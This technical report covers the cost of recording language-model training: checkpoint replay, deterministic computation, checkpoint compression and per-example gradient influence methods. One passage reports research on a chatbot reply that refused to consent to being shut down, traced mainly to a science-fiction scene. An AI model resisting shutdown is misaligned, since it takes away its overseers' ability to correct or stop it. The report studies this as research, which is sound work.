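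DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published design is detailed enough to compare the costs. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has three weight matrices. The table assumes 350,000 steps and four bytes per number.

| Logged at every step | Per step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Muon's running average, every value | 6.4 TB | 2.2 EB |
| Ten statistics for each expert matrix | 2.8 MB | 1 TB |
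| Projection to 4,096 numbers for each layer | 1 MB | 350 GB |
| Ten statistics for each layer | 2.4 KB | 0.9 GB |

If each update is randomly projected to 4,096 numbers, the typical error in comparing two updates is about 1.6% of the product of their lengths. Computing the projections would add less than 0.1% to the arithmetic of a training step, although generating the random matrix would take extra computation. Researchers could then check whether an update at one step resembled any other update in the run, which they cannot do from norms alone. They still could not tell which weights inside a layer had changed.

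Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues logged simple norms while training a 1.6-billion-parameter model at the company Gensyn (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). The query and key weights, which determine how tokens attend to one another, stopped growing between 120 and 180 billion tokens into training. From then on, weight decay outweighed the gradients. The input embeddings barely changed after about 250 billion tokens.

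The gradient norm also exposed a bug in an earlier attempt. It rose slowly for a long stretch, and the team traced the rise to an attention routine that was returning zero gradients for the query weights. The log showed roughly when the problem began, but finding the cause took a separate investigation. Summaries are most useful for choosing which steps to examine more closely, and examining them requires a stored copy of those steps or a way to recompute them.

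### Replay

To replay a stretch of training, researchers load the last full checkpoint before it and run the original training program forward on the same data in the same order. They can record anything during the replay, including the weights after every step or gradients for single examples. Some attribution methods, which differentiate through a stretch of training, depend on replay.

Open-1B was built so that its training could be replayed, and Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps of the 80,957-step run. Each weight takes two bytes, with no higher-precision master copy, and each optimizer moment takes four, so a full checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes and the whole set about 13 terabytes. Saving every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes.

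The data order takes almost no space to store, because a program can regenerate it from the random seed and a list of the source files. The order doesn't depend on the number of processors, so a replay on one machine processes the same text as the original cluster. Each checkpoint also needs a small record of the position in the data, containing the number of documents used from each source, the state of the random number generator and any text left over from the last document.

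Developers must also keep the data itself. At four bytes per token, the 30 trillion tokens used for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 would take up 120 terabytes, about as much as ten of its full checkpoints. If a developer later deleted some documents, for instance because a licence had expired, it could no longer exactly replay the batches that contained them.

### How many checkpoints to keep

More checkpoints cost more to store but shorten each replay. Suppose that a run costs C to train and that keeping one full checkpoint costs p. Researchers make Q queries, each asking for a window of w steps that is equally likely to begin anywhere in the run's S steps. With K evenly spaced checkpoints, the nearest earlier one is on average half an interval away, or S/(2K) steps. Each step costs C/S to recompute, so the total is

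K·p + Q·C/(2K) + Q·C·w/S.

The last term doesn't depend on K. Setting the derivative of the first two to zero gives

K = √(Q·C / (2p)).

At this value, storage costs as much as recomputing the steps that lead up to the windows. The number of checkpoints grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries require ten times as many checkpoints.

At the previous section's prices, training MAI-Base-1 costs $17 million, or about $76 per step. A full checkpoint takes 11.5 terabytes and costs $2,760 a year to keep in readable storage. If researchers make 100 queries in a year, each for a window of 100 steps, the best K is about 555 checkpoints, or one every 404 steps.

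| | Readable storage | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints kept | 555 | 2,480 |
| Steps between checkpoints | 404 | 90 |
| Storage for a year | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Recomputing steps before the windows | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Recomputing the windows | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Total | $3.8 million | $1.4 million |

Keeping a full checkpoint from every step for the same year would cost over $600 million. Archives suit replay well, because a researcher who is about to rerun hundreds of steps can usually wait a few hours for a checkpoint. (The archive figures leave out retrieval fees.)

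Saving a checkpoint every 404 steps means saving one about every 50 minutes of training. Lablup's cluster operators already saved checkpoints every one to three hours to recover from failures, so a developer would need to save somewhat more often than usual, but the main change would be to stop deleting the checkpoints.

Even spacing is best only if researchers are equally interested in every part of the run. By the same derivation, checkpoints should be twice as close together where queries are four times as frequent. A log of norms takes little compute or storage and could prompt extra saves during training when something starts to change. It could also help researchers choose which checkpoints to delete afterwards, once they know which stretches were uneventful.

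Replay still needs a large cluster. An average query, including the window itself, would take about 37 minutes on MAI-Base-1's original 8,192 processors and around 20 hours on 256. Academic researchers could afford to store a few of these checkpoints but would struggle to replay training from them.

### Whether a replay repeats the original

The cost calculation assumes that replay reproduces the original run. By default, replay usually does not, because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. In an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero in four-byte arithmetic, but doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

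A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the fastest routines add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition varies from run to run. This happens mainly in the backward pass of attention. Qiang and colleagues repeated identical backward passes and found maximum differences of 2 to 5 parts in ten thousand in the gradients.

Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation, because processors write tokens into the same memory in an order that can change between runs. DeepSeek fixed the order of those writes, gave processors separate buffers for their partial sums, and added the buffers together in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its deterministic routines as minimal but doesn't give a figure.

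Others have measured it:

| System | What became deterministic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3, as tested for *DASH* | Attention's backward pass | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| FlashAttention-3 and -4, as tested for *FoldAttention* | Attention's backward pass | 24% and 19% more time |
| *FoldAttention* | Training step of a 1-billion-parameter model | Within 0.5% of ordinary routines |
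| *OPEN-1B* | Whole run, across different kinds of hardware | About five times slower |

Attention's backward pass is only part of a training step, so the slowdown for the whole step is smaller than the figures in the first two rows. Qiang and colleagues sped up deterministic attention by rescheduling its work, which made whole transformer blocks about 5% faster on average. *FoldAttention* (2026) uses a sum that gives the same result whatever order the terms are added in, and three training runs of 2,000 steps with it produced bit-identical weights. For a run like MAI-Base-1, a 0.5% slowdown would cost $85,000, which is small compared with the cost of replay.

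Open-1B was so much slower because Gensyn set a stricter requirement, that results be identical across different kinds of processors. A deterministic routine gives the same answer each time on the same machine, but a different processor may add numbers in another order or round at different points. Gensyn wrote routines that give matching results on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary processors, partly by making all of them follow the conventions of the least capable. On the same 48 H100s, an optimized version of the training program without these guarantees ran about five times as fast.

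A developer that replays its own run on the original type of hardware can do so without matching results across different kinds of machine, but it has to keep the old software working and some of the old processors in service. This gets harder the longer it keeps the checkpoints. If a run's record needs to stay usable for ten years, Gensyn's approach may be the only dependable one, but a fivefold slowdown would have added $68 million to the cost of training MAI-Base-1.

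Restarts are easier to handle. Gensyn trained Open-1B in seven segments because of engineering problems, and each restart began from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. After every step, Gensyn computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, and it used the hashes from the repeated steps to confirm that the restarts had worked. Hashing took about six seconds per step because the program first had to copy the data off the graphics processors. A developer could avoid most of that time by hashing only the saved checkpoints.

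The log also has to include every intervention. When DeepSeek-V4's loss spiked, the training system automatically rolled back a short way and switched to a mode that used slightly older weights to select the experts for each token. To support an exact replay, a checkpoint saved in that mode must include either the older weights or the resulting expert selections. Operators may also change settings by hand, and a replay that omits one of those changes will diverge from the original run even if all its arithmetic is deterministic.

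Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model writes much of its own training text. A developer must save that text or make its generation deterministic too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes one set of deterministic routines that cut generation throughput by about 61.5%. The team behind the SGLang software later reduced the drop to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

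### What an approximate replay can show

Many existing runs were not deterministic, so researchers can replay them only approximately, and the differences become large over a whole run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice more from its original seed and found that the resulting models differed in behavior almost as much as models trained from new seeds.

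A replay from a nearby checkpoint has far fewer steps in which to drift. The first step differs from the original only by rounding, but the error grows with the length of the replay. Qiang and colleagues warn that such small differences can accumulate, but nobody seems to have published how far a replay of a few hundred steps would drift at frontier scale. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) found that deterministic operations only halved the error for a small image classifier, while requiring much more computation and lowering accuracy by more than a percentage point.

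Mixture-of-experts models may drift faster, since a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Yao and He found that such switches explained about 96% of the mismatch between two implementations of the same model, one for generating text and one for training. Recording the chosen experts and reusing them solved the problem and took 960 bytes per token. The same method would also help replay, but recording every choice for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 24 petabytes, the same storage as 1,900 full checkpoints.

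Developers can measure how far a replay drifts from the original run by continuing it to the next saved checkpoint and comparing the weights. If they also logged norms or projections at every step, they can see roughly where the two runs began to diverge. A close match would support using the replay to study gradual changes, or abrupt changes that appear at the same point in several replays, but it would not establish the exact path of any single weight.

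Rare events are the hardest to recover by replaying training. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their random seed, and two diverged while two stayed stable. A new seed is a much larger change than a rounding error, but a run close to instability may be sensitive to both. If a loss spike doesn't recur in a replay, researchers can't study how it formed, although its absence suggests that the data alone did not cause it.

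Replay also allows experiments that stored records do not. Researchers can rerun a window of training without some of its documents and see whether a structure still forms. With deterministic training, any difference from the original run must come from removing the documents, though some of it may just be the amplified effect of a small change. With approximate replay, researchers would have to run both versions several times to separate the effect of the documents from that of rounding, and pay for each run.

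## Compressing checkpoints and storing only the changes

Compression would keep the checkpoint from every step in fewer bytes, whereas replay stores only a few checkpoints and recomputes the rest. Because one training step changes each weight only slightly, a program could store one checkpoint in full and then record only the changes made by each later step.

### How much changes in one step

Nearly every weight changes at every training step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports fine-tuning a small robot-control model with a master copy that stores each weight in four bytes. At most 0.2% of the weights stayed exactly the same in a step.

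As the MAI-Base-1 example showed, many of these movements don't appear in two-byte checkpoints until they add up to a visible jump. The usual two-byte format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the values it can represent near a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) estimates that at a learning rate of 0.0001, updates added directly to bfloat16 weights will usually leave weights larger than about 0.03 unchanged.

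The share of stored values that change therefore falls with the learning rate. Suppose MAI-Base-1's weights kept their initial standard deviation of 0.02 and each moved by the full learning rate at every step. About 98% of the two-byte values would change in a step at the peak rate of 0.0002, and about 40% at the final rate of 0.00002. The real shares are probably lower, because noisy gradients partly cancel out in Adam's running average. Reinforcement learning uses much lower learning rates, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of two-byte values there stayed the same from one step to the next.

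### Lossless differences

Lossless methods reproduce the original exactly. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) compared successive public checkpoints of six language models bit by bit. The bits that set a weight's rough size rarely changed, while the lowest bits kept changing even near the end of training. The paper's program groups the stable bytes together and gives common byte values short codes, which shrinks the data to just under 60% of its original size.

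*ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) gets better compression by subtracting instead of comparing bits. The program numbers all the values the format can represent, in order, and records how many places each weight has moved. It uses the old weight to predict the size of this shift, because representable values lie closer together near zero, so a small weight moves more places for the same change in value. The compressed differences averaged 47% of the original size for the 7-billion-parameter Amber, 51% for a portion of BLOOM-176B, and 58% for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

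How well checkpoints compress also depends on the stage of training. For the small model Pythia-70M, the compressed size fell from 84% to 52% of the original over the run, mostly as the learning rate decayed.

Most of these checkpoints were a thousand or more steps apart, and checkpoints from consecutive steps should compress better. On Pythia-1.4B, each doubling of the gap between checkpoints added about half a bit per weight. If that trend held from a thousand steps down to one, a 16-bit weight that now takes nine bits would take about four, a quarter of its original size. Ashok tested consecutive steps only at the very start of training, when the learning rate was close to zero and the differences took up less than 1% of the original size.

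Compression could keep up with training. Each of MAI-Base-1's 8,192 processors would need to compress about 32 megabytes of two-byte weights per second, and ULPack compresses about 43 megabytes per second on one CPU core.

The four-byte master copy is harder to compress. A weight near 0.02 that changes by 0.00002 moves past about 10,000 possible four-byte values. Recording that change exactly takes about 14 bits, or about 17 or 18 at MAI-Base-1's peak learning rate, so an exact record of the master copy would need roughly two bytes per weight at every step.

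### BitSnap

When most stored values stay the same, a program can list only the ones that changed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BITSNAP*, describe a system that saves a base checkpoint and then, for each later one, writes a single bit per weight to mark whether it differs from the base. It adds two bytes for each weight that does. For n weights, of which c have changed, the difference takes

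n/8 + 2c bytes, instead of 2n.

The paper reports a compression ratio of 16 for the model's weights, which is the limit when almost nothing has changed, since each weight then takes about one bit instead of sixteen. Between two consecutive steps of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium, 15% of the weights changed, which gives a ratio of 4.7. In a test that started from step 25,000, the ratio stayed above 8 for the next ten steps, so no more than about 6% of the weights differed from the step 25,000 checkpoint.

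If more than 93.75% of the weights change, the method saves nothing. MAI-Base-1 might come close to that threshold at its peak learning rate. If 40% of the weights changed at the final learning rate, the compression ratio would be about 2.2.

BitSnap compresses the optimizer state by quantization, which rounds values to a small set of levels. It sorts the values in each tensor into up to 16 clusters, with more clusters near zero, where most values lie. It then rounds each value to one of 256 levels within its cluster. Each value takes 1.5 bytes instead of four, with one byte for the level and half a byte for the cluster. This gives a theoretical compression ratio of 2.67, though the paper's headline figure is 2.

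The system quantizes the master copy of the weights in the same way, which loses the fine detail of each movement. The tests covered pretraining of GPT-style models with up to 7 billion parameters. Resuming GPT-2 Medium from a quantized checkpoint changed its loss by about 4.5%. Errors in Adam's first moment averaged about ten times the size of the values, probably because many of those values are close to zero. Researchers could not reliably recover a batch's gradient from two such checkpoints, because the calculation multiplies errors in the moments by more than ten.

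Peng and colleagues cite a more aggressive system that reached a compression ratio of 70 by discarding small values, but they warn that the model's loss can jump when training resumes and take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover.

### LayerCheck

Layers change at different speeds, so a system could save only those that have changed enough. At each step, *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the average size of the change in a layer's weights by the average size of the weights, and adds up these ratios. When the total since the layer's last save passes a threshold, normally 0.001, the system saves the whole layer with its optimizer state. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save.

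LayerCheck was tested only in fine-tuning, on models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training took 11.7% to 20.0% longer when LayerCheck could save at every step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it wrote 1.2 terabytes over 1,692 steps, compared with 180 terabytes for full checkpoints.

The method saved so much space because it skipped 99.4% of the layer states. It saved most layers only about once every 200 steps, so the result is closer to a set of occasional checkpoints than to a record of every step. A rebuilt model also combines layers from different steps, so it may not match any model that existed during training. Training resumed from a rebuilt model still reached a final loss within 0.54% of that of an uninterrupted run. But an induction head normally relies on a component in an earlier layer, and a rebuilt model could contain an old version of one and a new version of the other.

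The published threshold would also save little storage in pretraining. At MAI-Base-1's peak learning rate, even if weights moved by only a tenth of that rate, every layer would pass the threshold at every step. The running measure of each layer's movement may be more useful to researchers than the saved layers. It adds almost nothing to training time, and researchers could use it to tell when a full checkpoint is worth keeping.

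### LowDiff and gradient records

The optimizer computes each update from its current state and the new gradient, so a full checkpoint and the gradients that followed it are enough to rebuild every later step. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes LowDiff, a system that uses this method and is designed for training that already compresses gradients to reduce network traffic. In the paper's tests, only the largest 1% of gradient values were sent. LowDiff writes the same compressed gradients to storage. To recover a step, it loads the last full checkpoint before that step and feeds the stored gradients to Adam in order.

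Saving a record at every step added 2.4% to 3.1% to training time in 1,000-step runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The largest model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on RedPajama, a pretraining dataset. For a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 model, each record took up 541 megabytes, compared with 8.7 gigabytes for a full checkpoint. Recovery reproduced Qwen3-4B's weights and optimizer state exactly. Applying one stored gradient took 0.09 seconds, while recomputing a step took 2.1 seconds.

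At the same size per parameter, records for all of MAI-Base-1's steps would take about 153 petabytes, and full checkpoints could be recovered from them. But compressing the gradients changes the training. In Yao and colleagues' test, it raised Qwen3-4B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 15.42 to 15.70. Developers with fast networks have little reason to accept the higher error. A second version, LowDiff+, works without gradient compression, but it saves no space because it uses the gradients to update a copy of the model in main memory and then stores ordinary full checkpoints.

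Developers could still store uncompressed gradients. At two bytes per parameter, these would take as much space as two-byte weights, but developers could also use them to recover the master copy and both moments. Researchers would also have the gradient of each batch directly. If the optimizer receives four-byte gradients, an exact record would take twice as much space. Adam updates each weight separately, so rebuilding its steps avoids the long sums that make ordinary replay hard to reproduce. The record must include any factor used to scale down large gradients.

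### What compression leaves to store

The table applies the ratios above to Llama 3 405B and MAI-Base-1, whose uncompressed two-byte weights came to 935 and 431 petabytes. The single-step estimate is based on both the trend in Ashok's results and BitSnap's finding that 15% of weights changed, which happen to give similar answers.

| Record of every step | Share of original size | Llama 3 405B | MAI-Base-1 |
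|---|---|---|---|
| Two-byte weights, ratios measured over long gaps | 47–58% | 440–540 PB | 200–250 PB |
| Two-byte weights, single-step estimate | 21–25% | 200–230 PB | 90–110 PB |
| Four-byte master copy, estimate | about 50% | about 940 PB | about 430 PB |
| Full checkpoints, quantized as in BitSnap | 50% | 2.8 EB | 1.3 EB |
| Full checkpoints, rebuilt from two-byte gradients | 17% | 935 PB | 431 PB |

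With the measured ratios, storing MAI-Base-1's weights would cost $4 million to $5 million a month, and the total would match the cost of training after about four months instead of two. The single-step estimate lowers the monthly cost to about $2 million. That is still over $20 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for the replay example in the previous section, including the recomputation.

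Compression can also make replay cheaper. Halving the size of a full checkpoint would raise the most economical number to keep by about 40% and cut the combined cost of storing checkpoints and recomputing the steps before each window from $3.0 million to $2.1 million. However, exact replay needs lossless compression, and Ashok did not test ULPack on optimizer state.

### How errors build up

BitSnap compares every checkpoint with a fixed base, so a researcher needs only two files to rebuild any checkpoint. But the differences grow with distance from the base, so the system has to save a new base regularly. Differences between consecutive checkpoints are smaller, but rebuilding the hundredth checkpoint means applying a hundred of them in order, and one damaged file makes every later checkpoint unrecoverable. Saving a full copy every hundred checkpoints limits both problems and adds only 1%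 to 3% to the storage.

Lossless differences introduce no error, however long the chain. If a program instead rounds each difference separately, with a typical error of s, the error after k steps is about s·√k when the individual errors are random, but it can reach k·s when they all have the same sign. This can happen when the program drops small changes. For example, if it drops any change below 0.00002, a weight that drifts by 0.00001 per step will never appear to move. After 1,000 steps the record will be wrong by 0.01, which is half the standard deviation of MAI-Base-1's initial weights.

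The usual solution is to compare each new checkpoint with the rebuilt version of the previous checkpoint instead of its original, so that the next difference includes any movement the program dropped. Miahi and Belilovsky use a similar method when training machines exchange updates. Each machine keeps the parts it did not send and can send them in the next round. The error in any one checkpoint then stays small, but the drifting weight will appear to stand still and then jump, so a researcher trying to link its movement to a particular batch could pick the wrong one.

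### Whether compressed copies suit interpretability

BitSnap, LayerCheck and LowDiff used loss curves, perplexity and benchmark scores to test whether training resumed well. No published test seems to have checked whether a circuit, or the shape of the loss around a checkpoint, survives compression. Successful resumption is weak evidence that either survives, because further training can repair the damage, whereas a researcher studies the damaged checkpoint without training it further.

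Two-byte weights, stored losslessly, should be enough for studying what a model computes at a single step, but they leave out small changes that can matter. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which one optimizer step with four-byte weights raised a model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84, while the two-byte copy did not change. This is a single experiment in reinforcement learning, where updates are especially small, but it shows that changes too small for a two-byte checkpoint to record can together have a large effect on behaviour.

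*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of fidelity. It examines the total change in weights over post-training, and finds that two-byte storage had already erased 26% to 79% of the individual changes in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It then sets more of the small changes to zero and recalculates several measures of the update. One measure stayed within 10% of its original value until about 90% of the changes were zero in models trained on human preferences, but had halved at 93% in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Another measure began to fall much earlier, so a compression method that preserves one property of an update may distort another.

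Researchers could test this for circuits without training a new model. They could compress Pythia's public checkpoints with each method, repeat an existing analysis of when induction heads form, and see whether the timing changes.

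## Tracing the effect of each batch

A gradient saved at every step would show only the combined effect of all the passages in a batch on the weights. To connect a change in the model to particular training data, researchers need a separate gradient for each passage. Without compression, these gradients would take up far more space than a copy of the whole model saved at every step.

### Per-example gradients and influence functions

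The per-example gradient gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on one training example, usually a single passage of text. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a batch of m examples changed the model's loss on some other text, called the query. Under stochastic gradient descent with learning rate α, the change from that one step is approximately

−(α/m) × (g₁·q + g₂·q + … + gₘ·q),

where q is the query's own gradient at the same weights. Each dot product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives one example's share of the change. A positive value means that the example lowered the query's loss. Under Adam the split is less exact, because of the optimizer's running averages.

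An influence function estimates a longer-term effect: how some measured property f of the finished model would change if developers removed example i and trained again. The property might be the loss on a query or the probability of a particular answer. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The estimate is

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ,

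where n is the number of training examples, ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Removing the example takes away its pull on the weights, gᵢ. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the missing pull into a movement. The weights shift a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and only slightly where it curves steeply. The dot product with ∇f then gives the change in f.

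The formula assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. Language models usually stop before reaching a minimum, and many different weight settings fit the data equally well, so H may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is to replace H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. Bayesian influence functions, which the next section covers, avoid the inverse by sampling weights near a checkpoint.

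The score therefore estimates how the finished model would change if someone nudged it to fit the example slightly better or worse, while penalising any change in its weights or in its outputs on other data. It no longer estimates the result of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local estimate to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a model's representations, which researchers in developmental interpretability most want to explain. An influence score can suggest which data support a behaviour in the finished model, but it is weak evidence about how the underlying structure formed.

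The scores can still help explain behaviour. The same paper examined a reply in which a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down. In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage found was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". From this and similar cases, Grosse and colleagues concluded that the models' role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

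### EK-FAC and the second pass over the data

A gradient has one entry for every weight. At two bytes per entry, one example's gradient takes 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 62.4 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter one. If MAI-Base-1's passages were 4,096 tokens long, each batch would contain about 33,000 of them, and storing a gradient for each passage would take up to 63 petabytes. Storing these gradients for seven steps would take more space than storing the weights from every step of the run.

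The Hessian is larger still, with 6.4 × 10^19 entries for 8 billion weights. Older methods avoided writing it out by approximating H⁻¹ times a gradient over thousands of iterations, each of which took about as much compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which was much faster and about as accurate.

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs x and the gradient δ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The method assumes that x and δ vary independently, so it can build the layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices, the averages of xxᵀ and δδᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 281 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 34 million in total.

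The eigenvectors of the small matrices define a set of directions in weight space. EK-FAC measures the average squared gradient along each direction and uses it as the curvature there, which partly corrects for the independence assumption. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, EK-FAC rotates it into these directions, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus the damping, and rotates the result back.

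This makes H⁻¹ practical to compute, but researchers still need gᵢ for every training example, which takes a forward and a backward pass over the whole training set. Pretraining uses most of its data only once or a few times, so one more pass costs about as much as the training itself. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that this often costs more than $1 million. For MAI-Base-1, it would cost about $17 million at the prices used earlier.

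EK-FAC also has to repeat the pass for each new group of queries, because the gradients are too large to store. Choe and colleagues estimated that tracing 256 queries to a billion tokens of text with Llama 3 8B would take 11,300 hours on an Nvidia A100. Their setup compared only four queries at a time. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that dozens of queries could share each pass. They also tried searching only passages that shared words with the query, although this can miss related passages that are worded differently. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and used only some of the model's layers.

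Better software has extended these methods to larger models, but the pass over the training data still takes substantial compute. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a compressed form of EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 processors. The system scored 5.6 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, against four queries. At that speed, scoring a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million processor-hours.

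### Compressing each gradient

Researchers can avoid repeated passes by storing a compressed version of each gradient once and comparing every later query with the stored versions.

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced along with a software package called LogIX, compresses a gradient without computing it in full. It multiplies each token's x and δ by small fixed matrices, usually random ones, to produce two short vectors, then multiplies those vectors together and sums the results over the passage. This gives the same result as projecting the full gradient, with far less work. To reduce the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers, an ordinary random projection needs a 128-terabyte matrix, while LoGra's matrices take up about one gigabyte.

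For Llama 3 8B, the stored gradients for a billion tokens took up 3.5 terabytes, and computing them would take about 59 hours on one A100. Comparing 256 queries with all the stored gradients would then take less than two hours, whereas EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours. Choe and colleagues stopped at a billion tokens because they ran out of storage, not computing time.

Storing more numbers per gradient makes the scores more accurate, but the files take up more space and take longer to read. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LoGra search spent 96% of its time loading gradients. Its method treats each layer's projected gradient as a grid of numbers and approximates it as the product of one column and one row. A 128 by 128 grid then takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

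For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, approximating the grid with one column and one row captured only 31% to 39% of its total squared size, but the space saved can be used for a much larger grid. The table compares the methods on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. To measure accuracy, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the examples ranked most influential for a query and recorded how much more probable the query's text became.

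| Method | Storage | Search time for 1,000 queries | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| LoRIF, same grid | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| LoRIF, grid 64 times as large | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |

EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection) chooses more carefully which directions to keep. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, describe a procedure that handles each weight matrix separately:

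- It rotates the gradient into EK-FAC's directions and keeps the 262,144 with the highest curvature.
- It divides each coordinate by the square root of its curvature plus the damping. After this rescaling, the influence score is a plain dot product.
- It uses a sample of 10,000 training examples to find the 2,048 combinations of these coordinates that account for most of the gradients' size.
- It stores only the sign of each of the 2,048 values, in one bit, and a single two-byte number for their average size.

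Each weight matrix therefore takes 258 bytes per training example. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 has 448 such matrices, so an example takes about 116 kilobytes instead of 62.4 gigabytes. Documents averaging about 500 tokens took 0.247 seconds each to process on an Nvidia B200. Although the one-bit method keeps only the signs, its scores on GPT-2 had a correlation of about 0.9 with scores from 16-bit values.

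### Extrapolating to 15 trillion tokens

No published study has tested any of these methods on a full pretraining corpus. The table extrapolates from the measurements above to 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount used to train Llama 3 405B or Kimi K2. The extrapolation assumes that storage and time grow in proportion to the data, and that each passage is 500 tokens long for EOGP and 512 for LoRIF.

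| Method and model | Storage | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra, Llama 3 8B | 53 PB | 0.9 million A100 hours |
| LoRIF, Apertus 70B, smaller grid | 2.8 PB | 2.9 million H200 hours |
| LoRIF, Apertus 70B, larger grid | 11 PB | 3.1 million H200 hours |
| EOGP, OLMo 2 32B | 3.5 PB | 2.1 million B200 hours |

At $4 per processor-hour, the EOGP pass would cost $8.2 million. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data, at the speed Microsoft achieved with MAI-Base-1, would take 1.9 million processor-hours and cost $7.7 million. Tracing all the training data would therefore roughly double the processor bill. Storage would cost far less, about $69,000 a month. A search has to read all the stored data, which would take 6.4 hours at the 151 gigabytes per second that Lablup measured, but many queries could share one reading.

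Using longer passages, with one code for every 4,096 tokens, would reduce storage to about 420 terabytes. Each score would then cover several pages of text, and computing time would be about the same.

Mixture-of-experts models may need far more storage, because EOGP's codes grow with the number of weight matrices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 70,000 expert matrices. At 258 bytes per matrix, the code for one passage would take 18 megabytes. The codes for 15 trillion tokens, split into 500-token passages, would take 545 petabytes, more than the weights from every step of MAI-Base-1. Developers could keep fewer coordinates for each expert or compress several experts together, but the loss of accuracy is hard to predict because the published tests of LoGra, LoRIF and EOGP all used dense models.

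Each of these stores describes a single checkpoint, normally the last. They record how training on each passage would change the finished model, which may differ greatly from how the passage changed the model when it first appeared in training. To study development this way, researchers would have to repeat the pass at several checkpoints or record the gradients during training.

### The retraining test

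Influence scores are predictions about retraining, so the most direct way to check them is to retrain. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets, each containing half the training data, and train a new model on each. They predict how well each model will do on a query by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results, averaged over many queries. A perfect method would score 1 and random guessing about 0.

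Li and colleagues trained five small GPT-2 models on each of 100 subsets of a text collection, or 500 training runs in total. The correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for LoRIF at its most accurate setting, and 0.31 for LoGra. It was only 0.01 for comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts, a method that uses far fewer computing resources. Even the highest of these correlations is modest. Some of the shortfall may come from chance differences between training runs, which the researchers reduced by averaging the five models.

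The same test is too expensive for a frontier model. For MAI-Base-1, a hundred training runs on half the data would cost about $850 million. Researchers working with large models therefore use substitutes, such as the extra training step in the LoRIF comparison. Heo and colleagues instead checked how closely EOGP's rankings matched those of uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, which they could also retrain, methods that agreed better with EK-FAC usually had a higher LDS. The correlation between LDS and agreement on the top 20 examples was 0.95.

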